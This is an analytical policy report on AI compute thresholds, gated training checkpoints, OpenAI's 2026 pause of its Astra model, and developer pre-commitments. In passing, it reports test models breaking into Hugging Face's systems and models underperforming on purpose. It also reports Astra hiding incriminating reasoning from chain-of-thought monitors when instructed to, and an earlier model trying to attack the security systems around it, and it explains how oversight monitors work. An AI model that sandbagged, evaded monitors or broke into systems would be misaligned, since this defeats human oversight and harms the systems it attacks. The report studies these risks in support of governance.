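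Barnett sees two ways to contain a dangerous model after it has been trained. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as weapons design, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either kind of inspection would have to cover small clusters. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that avoids such monitoring by letting people keep running every existing model, because none seemed dangerous enough to need it. They made that judgement in August 2025, about six months before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Any model finished before the treaty takes effect would remain available, so each year of delay adds capabilities that the treaty was not designed to remove.

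### Which losses Barnett thinks governments could reverse

Barnett's ratings of the fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI are as follows.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; new ways of building AI, including longer computation during use; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of models that can survive without human help |
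| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; a lack of deterrence |

These ratings are Barnett's own judgement. He works for an institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and he gives no scoring method that others could apply. The labels are also rough. He rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, yet writes that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

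The overall pattern is still plausible. The top row is mainly knowledge and files, which people can easily copy, while the bottom row is mainly political choices and technical failures, which governments can correct. But a reversible problem can still cause an irreversible one. Barnett lists eight of the other developments, including the refusal of inspections, as possible direct causes of a dangerous model. A government that refused inspectors might decide to admit them two years later, after a rival had already trained the model.

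### How thresholds decay

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to achieve the same results with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability is now *k* times the threshold and falls by a factor of *r* each year, developers will be able to reach that capability without exceeding the threshold after ln *k* / ln *r* years.

The factor *r* is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues, in an influential 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, put it at about 3. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 post by Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, gives much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. Scher plotted how the smallest amount of computation used to reach each of several performance levels on a set of standard tests fell over time. A weighted average of the trends was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.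 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | A capability ten times above the threshold slips under it in | A capability a hundred times above, in |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The treaty's two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so the last column also shows how long a capability would take to go from needing a training run just above the ban threshold to needing one small enough to require no permission.

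The 60-fold figure is the least reliable. Scher's trends for individual performance levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and some rested on only two or three models. One critic replied that newer models may be better trained for the tests than for real work, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's range is 2 to 50. Even at 2-fold a year, a capability that now takes ten times the threshold's compute to train would fall below the threshold in 3.3 years, so the estimates differ only on how soon a threshold fails.

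Small clusters may benefit less from this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced well-known improvements one at a time in small models to measure how much computation each saved. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found. The biggest improvement was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It saved far more computation in large runs than in small ones.

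The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the treaty's lower threshold is 10,000 times higher. Clusters small enough for the treaty to ignore could therefore run far larger training runs than the experiments tested, so the finding offers limited reassurance about leaving them out. Epoch AI calculates from the same study that efficiency improved about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, and notes that the study largely leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

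Some of those gains come from distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI mentions an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the computation. If distillation explains much of the decay, a ban on larger runs would slow the decay, because developers would have no new, stronger models to distil. Nobody knows by how much, because all the estimates come from years in which the strongest models kept improving.

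Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction subjects more people to the rules. Scher and colleagues expect that if efficiency kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Capping the size of training runs would not stop this research, because people can test many ideas on small models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI systems may take over this research relatively early, in which case thresholds would lose their effect even faster.

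Baker and colleagues think that keeping a specific capability out of reach indefinitely is probably not viable. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has those capabilities. On this view, a threshold that lasts two years succeeds if software makers use that time to fix their products. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last decades, so they would consider the same threshold a failure.

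### Ways around a threshold

Developers can also evade a threshold without becoming more efficient, through distributed training, which spreads one run over many small clusters connected by the internet. A hundred groups with 16 unregistered H100s each could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they lost no efficiency by working apart. They would lose some, but Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss.

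The treaty forbids such a project, so the difficulty is finding it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering their permitted size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

Inference scaling is another way to get around a limit on training compute. A model that computes for longer before it answers can solve harder problems with the same weights, and the limit doesn't count this computation. If a dangerous result requires a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce it, and inspectors would already be watching those, but the limit offers no protection against dangerous results that require little.

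Post-training also takes little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, one form of it, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training. But post-training alone gave GLM-5.3 its gains in hacking skill. The treaty's separate limit for older models covers the largest post-training runs, but a run that uses 1 per cent of the computation of a 10²⁴ FLOP pre-training run uses only 10²² FLOP and needs no permission.

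### Surveillance, power and poor targeting

The measures described so far would give governments a detailed view of private computing. Baker and colleagues reply that verifiers can ignore computing that uses fewer than thousands of chips and can keep what they examine confidential. Scher and colleagues reply that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, that companies would keep their data centres, and that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

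These replies are fairly convincing for chips but much less so for people. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to progress. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments already watch nuclear scientists, so such monitoring is possible, but extending it to a much more widely used technology could still do harm.

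Critics also fear that the treaty would concentrate power. Its governing council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could limit world production of AI chips and might be able to switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This will persuade only those who believe a superintelligence may be near. Baker and colleagues propose a more modest safeguard that doesn't depend on this belief. They would require the consent of several parties for any checking device that can also disable chips.

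The third objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, who calls the link between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". A large model for forecasting the weather might exceed a limit while a small model trained to break into computers stays under it.

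*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that computation is an indirect measure but defends it as objective and available early. Tests of dangerous capabilities can miss unforeseen dangers, so the paper would use these tests to adjust the threshold over time. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

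A poorly targeted threshold does more harm if it triggers a ban, which prevents useful work, than if it triggers a report or closer scrutiny, which only adds some paperwork.

### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold in this milder way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before training does. A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

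Under this duty, the developer must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for permission. Notification after training is still useful because the Commission can then examine the model. The duty therefore weakens when the training run ends but does not expire.

The Act may apply even if the developer never sells the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act. If they were, a developer could train a model and use it for its own research without telling the Commission.

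The Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has become less effective since the Act entered into force in August 2024, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen. If it falls 3-fold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 needed only about a ninth as much two years later. If it falls 10-fold a year, the same capability needed a hundredth as much, or 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission counts a language model as general-purpose. The Commission says it is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

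The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before gaining these powers, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then, several of the models discussed here, including Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, had finished training.

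## Stop-or-continue checks during a training run

Under the EU's duty to notify, a developer must tell regulators that a large run is coming but does not have to wait for their answer. A gated checkpoint is stricter because the developer tests the model partway through training and may continue only if the results meet conditions set in advance. Whoever designs the gate has to decide who runs the tests, what the tests measure, which results stop the run and who may restart it.

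Stopping a run is fairly easy to undo, because the developer can continue from the saved copy. Restarting can cause small technical problems. *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI's account of training a language model, reports that their software lost the planned order of the training data when a run resumed on a different arrangement of chips, a problem their engineers later fixed. But a pause mostly just delays the run, while a skill that training has put into the weights is much harder to remove. As with the delayed release in the worked example, the pause is worthwhile only if the developer learns or fixes something in the meantime.

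### Four gates and a vote

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a detailed system of gates for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and runs it as a single project. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a takeover would be wise. The project would have four kinds of gate, which differ in what a refusal to proceed can still prevent.

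| Gate | What the board decides | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Whether the run may begin | The capability coming into existence |
| After pre-training | Whether post-training may begin | The skills that post-training would add |
| Before internal deployment | Whether staff may use the model, and for what | Harm from that use, though not theft of the weights |
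| Before each new permission | Whether the model may have, for example, an internet connection | Harm that depends on the extra access |

The board can prevent the most by refusing a run before pre-training starts, but it also knows the least then because there is no model to test. It has to judge from the plans for the run and from earlier models.

At every gate the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. The board would consist of civilians with technical expertise, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Continuing a run, or resuming one after a pause, would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the board's size, but suggests appointing members in the same way as for the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five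 members. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, two doubtful members could stop the run. They would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, because the burden of proof would be on the staff who wanted to continue.

Pre-training can last for months, and none of the four gates falls in the middle of it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff file mandatory reports roughly every quarter, whenever the computation has grown by a set multiple, and whenever the model shows a skill on a prepared list. Any member of the technical staff could also halt the run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need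 approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

An employee with the power to halt a run immediately could abuse it to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a weaker version where staff may only request a pause and a review team must answer quickly. However, Hastings-Woodhouse considers an immediate halt more cautious, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours. The stronger version seems better, since an unnecessary pause of an hour does little harm to a run that lasts for months.

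The bigger problem is that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. If the board kept strictly to the rule, the gate would work as a ban until the science improved. But the board might accept a weaker case if it feared another country was about to overtake the project. At every stage, a private developer with competitors has the same temptation not to honour a gate.

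### Why the run must stop before the model is dangerous

A model can keep improving after a test, so the score that stops a run has to be lower than the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose testers rate hacking skill on a 100-point scale and a model is dangerous at 70. Training can add as many as 8 points between tests. Post-training and better tools can add as many as 12 more. The run must then stop at 70 − 8 − 12 = 50.

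| What the developer allows for | Run stops at | The finished model could score almost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 90 |
| Progress between tests | 62 | 82 |
| Progress between tests, post-training and tools | 50 | 70 |

If the line is at 50, a checkpoint that scores 49 may continue. It could score 57 by the next test, at which point the run stops, but post-training and tools could still raise that copy to 69. If the line is at 62, a checkpoint that scores 61 could reach 69 by the next test and 81 after post-training and tools. The 12 points added by post-training and tools matter even if the developer has no plans to post-train the model, because a thief could do it with comparatively little computation.

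Testing more often allows a higher stopping line. By Hastings-Woodhouse's account, OpenAI's safety policy called for tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computation. If each doubling adds 4 points, a fourfold increase adds 8. Testing at each doubling instead of each fourfold increase then cuts the gap between tests from 8 points to 4 and lets the run continue to 54. Testing only at each sixfold increase widens the gap to about 10 points and lowers the line to about 48. These estimates assume steady progress, and a skill that appeared suddenly could use up the whole margin between two tests.

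If the developer keeps training while experts argue over a test's results, the model may gain several points before anyone reaches a decision. The developer therefore has to either pause the run until then or set a margin large enough to cover the progress made in the meantime.

A wide margin will also stop harmless runs. A run whose checkpoint scores 52 has to stop even if full post-training would only have raised the score to 60. The developer can reduce this waste by post-training a copy of the checkpoint and measuring the gain instead of assuming the worst. If the copy gained 5 points and the developer had good reason to think that nobody could get more, it could raise the line from 50 to 57. The experiment would produce a more capable copy, which the developer would have to guard.

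### What scores during training leave out

SII and Xinxu AI ran this kind of experiment for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a model was still improving, so that they wouldn't end an expensive run too early. Their model, 801-30B-A3B, has 30 billion weights and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). *No Second Run* describes how they took checkpoints from different points in the run, lightly fine-tuned each on the same examples, and tested it again. The examples amounted to less than a thousandth of the text in the full run.

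| Part of the run | Average score without fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | 60.96 to 60.76 | 65.34 to 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | 64.59 to 65.21 | 70.54 to 72.93 |

The two columns come from different sets of tests, so the trends matter more than the gap between them, which does not measure what fine-tuning added. Without fine-tuning, the model appeared to have stopped improving in both periods. With fine-tuning, its scores rose between all but one pair of neighbouring checkpoints in each period. Testers who looked only at the scores without fine-tuning might have concluded that nothing had changed since their last check.

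Fine-tuning also changed the order of the checkpoints. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the best raw score came third after fine-tuning, and the one in sixth place came first. The rank correlation between raw and fine-tuned scores (1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders) was 0.80 among thirteen checkpoints from the earlier part of the run and 0.44 among ten from the later part. Raw scores were therefore a poorer guide towards the end of the run, when a safety decision would probably be most urgent.

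The gains were only 1.5 to 2.4 points, and SII and Xinxu AI fine-tuned each checkpoint once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They tested general skills such as mathematics and programming, and their model is small by the standards of leading developers. The experiment is good evidence that raw scores can fail to show progress, but a developer could not use it to decide whether to allow 12 or 30 points for post-training.

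Prompt format also affects the score. The same checkpoint's score depended, for instance, on whether it saw worked examples first, and the best format changed during training. SII and Xinxu AI therefore tried every available format and kept the highest score. Testers looking for dangerous skills have reason to do the same, since an attacker would use whichever prompt worked best.

A single score also leaves out how quickly a model learns from further training, which SII and Xinxu AI call learning aptitude. They found that scores usually rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of extra training data:

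*s*(*N*) = *b* + *k* log₁₀(*N* / *N*₀)

Here *N* is the amount of extra data, *b* is the score at the first measurement, taken after an amount *N*₀, and *k* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in data. A model that starts at 40 and gains 10 points per tenfold increase needs 1,000 times the initial amount of data to reach the danger line at 70. A model that starts at 35 but gains 20 points needs only about 56 times the initial amount, so it is much closer to being dangerous despite its lower score.

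Testers measure this slope by fine-tuning a model and recording its progress at several points, which takes longer than giving it one exam. SII and Xinxu AI used learning aptitude to compare different models and left comparisons between checkpoints of one run to future work. Nobody has shown how well learning aptitude would predict the final skill of a half-trained model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

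These checks rely on the model performing as well as it can. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The model could then pass a check because it seemed less capable than it was.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results show that a model can now fool this kind of check, but not whether one would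 do so uninstructed during a training run.

Light fine-tuning before the test is a partial remedy, because it can also bring out skills a model is hiding, as it often did with Roger's password-locked models. When testers cannot overcome the problem, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) prescribes a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. If testers thought a model might be hiding up to 10 points, the stop line in the example would fall from 50 to 40.

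### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

The *Preparedness Framework* also contained a stop-or-continue check, which OpenAI had to apply to Astra in August 2026. The policy sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions. OpenAI could thus end the halt by setting its own standard, without any outsider's agreement.

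In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. In response, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and examined each job individually before letting it resume. It also halted for two weeks reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training that rewards good attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to deploy, including some of the training for Astra.

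Astra had played no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let other work continue. This partial pause was milder than the phrase "halt further development" suggests, but the policy permits it once the company has specified adequate safeguards.

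OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week halt in RL was over, but OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The company was training and testing on a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time any leading developer had slowed a model because of its hacking skill.

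The company also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all RL training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After the finding of 7 August, it added every other use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

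OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference is the computation a model uses when it works on a task, and RL requires a lot of it because the model makes so many attempts. The percentage varies widely between jobs, and it applies only to the monitored inference, not to the whole training run.

If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI aims to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. The teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, so doubt favours stopping, as it does on Hastings-Woodhouse's board. The whole process may take an hour, during which a fast-working model could take many further actions.

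日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the 30-minute limits still apply, nearly all of the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond. OpenAI also trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

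The 30-minute rule responds only to what a model does, so a well-behaved model could become extremely good at hacking without setting off an alarm. A developer therefore still needs the capability tests at gated checkpoints.

### The restart and Astra's release

When OpenAI announced the pause, its safety lead Mia Glaese said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI restarted the large RL run ten days later, on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements but gives no test result that the run had to achieve first. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in early September.

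On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, a conclusion that had taken 25 days to reach. It was the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in its training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of a browser that runs a website's code. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving that test. Experts also watched the model break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

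OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the alarm, and limited access to its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. The large training run it had paused was meant for future versions of Astra, so the release did not depend on it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already said that the next model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026).

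As evidence that Astra was safe enough, OpenAI described tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that passing such tests does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

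### An incident as the trigger, the developer as the judge

OpenAI showed that a leading developer can pause its most important training, use the time to improve security, and then resume. This weakens the objection that such runs are too expensive to stop. It is less clear that a routine test would have stopped the training.

OpenAI describes the two-week halt as a response to the July incident, in which a model had already done something the company was trying to prevent. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had tools that could detect such behaviour but had not used them on that evaluation because it had underestimated the system. The same misjudgement could cause a stop-or-continue check to fail, since a developer that expects little from a model may test it less thoroughly. Altman, however, said that no single event had been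 decisive and that OpenAI had acted on accumulated research findings.

The tests of early August led OpenAI to pause the Astra work that fell short of the new security rules, but only when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. In terms of the 100-point example, OpenAI stopped at about 70 instead of 50. Astra probably already had the skill by 7 August, so the pause came too late to prevent it. The pause still left the company time to protect the weights better and prepare safeguards before customers had access.

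OpenAI also ran the main tests itself, decided what the results meant, wrote the new security requirements and judged that it had met them. It told the White House about its plans voluntarily. Forlini found it hard to say whether the new rules were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the incident. Commenters quoted by 刘 argued that outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a pause because a run is going badly. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its growth, which gave it some reason to avoid a delay, but also some reason to present any delay favorably.

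The pause also did not bind anyone else. Pachocki called for ways to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and countries. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

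In November OpenAI began to let outsiders examine its work more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These organisations could make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a bad result. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, an outside expert on the board could also vote to keep the run stopped.

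## Promises made before the temptation to break them

When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, it followed a policy it had written more than a year earlier, before it had such a model to hold back. A promise like this is a pre-commitment, in which a developer binds itself to an action it may later be tempted not to take. The developer gives up little by making the promise while nobody knows whether it will ever have to shelve anything, but keeping it is harder once a finished model is ready to sell.

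### Why sincere promises fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by giving up options. A bank lends money only because the borrower cannot decide later not to repay. Schelling counted being open to lawsuits as one of a company's privileges, because nobody would sign a contract with a company that could ignore its contracts.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott studied the same difficulty in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if the best action to announce in advance is no longer best when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Once the houses are up, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this and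 build despite the announcement. The government need not have lied, because at each date it does what is best from then on.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took his model of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The plan worked because he made it before he heard the song and because the crew, who had wax in their ears and couldn't hear it, controlled the ropes.

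### A promise worth 3 and a release worth 10

Suppose a developer promises to shelve any model that fails a safety test. If customers, staff and regulators believe the promise, their trust is worth 3 to the developer. Releasing a failed model would be worth 10. When a model does fail, the developer has already benefited from their trust, so it compares the 10 with what it would lose by breaking the promise. The promise holds only if that loss is more than 10. Outsiders can work this out too, and they have no reason to trust the developer if it would lose less than 10.

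Whether a developer will agree to such a high cost depends on when someone asks. If the developer thinks the model will fail with probability *p*, binding itself is worth 3 − 10*p*.

| Moment | Chance of failure, as the developer sees it | Value of binding itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 per cent | 2 |
| During training, after worrying results | 30 per cent | 0 |
| After the model has failed | 100 per cent | −7 |

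The deadline for a pre-commitment is therefore when the developer learns the result. In practice it comes earlier, because early checkpoints give the developer a good idea of the result. The penalty has the same deadline, because a developer that promises first and leaves the penalty for later will have no reason to accept one once the model fails.

Reputation can supply some of the penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by breaking its promise, but would lose trust worth 3 a year for four years. It would lose 12 in total, so it keeps the promise. Reputation protects less as the stakes rise, because a company that expects its next model to determine who dominates the industry may not care much about what customers think of it afterwards. Secrecy also weakens any penalty. If outsiders have only an even chance of discovering the breach, the penalty must exceed 20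 to outweigh the gain of 10.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky applied this kind of reasoning to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, called a tripwire, and to delay training or release until those protections are ready.

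Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, no specialist experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 per cent. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause development when a model came close to the tripwire.

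Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices try to build and release a biological weapon. Testers can give volunteers similar laboratory work with harmless substitutes or, more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. These tasks are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly at them is probably far from the tripwire. A developer can leave a safety margin by acting as soon as a model does well at them.

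Karnofsky hoped that such promises would appeal to people who think the danger is imminent and to people who doubt it will ever come. The worked example supports him, because a sceptic who puts the chance of failure at 1 per cent still values binding at 2.9, almost the whole benefit of the trust. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks along these lines. They also promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

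*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty built on if-then commitments. In a LessWrong discussion of it, a critic asked whether the idea was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there. That description fits a tripwire set at the dangerous level itself, but not one set lower, with a safety margin like a gated checkpoint's.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from large commercial opportunities for long. He wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation, which he thought might be possible after about two years. In the meantime, he suggested an "escape clause", under which a developer could stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was about to overtake it. The clause makes the rest of the promise easier to believe, because it releases the developer when the temptation to break the promise is strongest. It also makes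 the promise less useful, especially if the developer decides for itself how close the rival is.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic has the longest public record of such a promise. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Anthropic told the public that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. The policy grouped the procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter rules for more dangerous models.

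Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a log of the revisions since then. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed Version 3.4 as current.

| Version | What changed | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A general case that a model is far from danger replaces tests specified in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
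| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | One company cannot make the industry safe by stopping alone |
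| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower reading of when AI has automated AI research | The threshold had proved hard to define |

The first three revisions changed the tests and the security rules but kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. That version also relaxed the security standard, and it took effect eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's reasoning may have been sound, since a biological weapon is more likely to come from one of many users who get round a model's safeguards than from a theft by an employee. But Anthropic made the change when it was about to have to meet the standard, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or avoiding a requirement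 that was inconvenient.

Version 3.0 changed the promise itself. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or helps to double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own precautions are as good.

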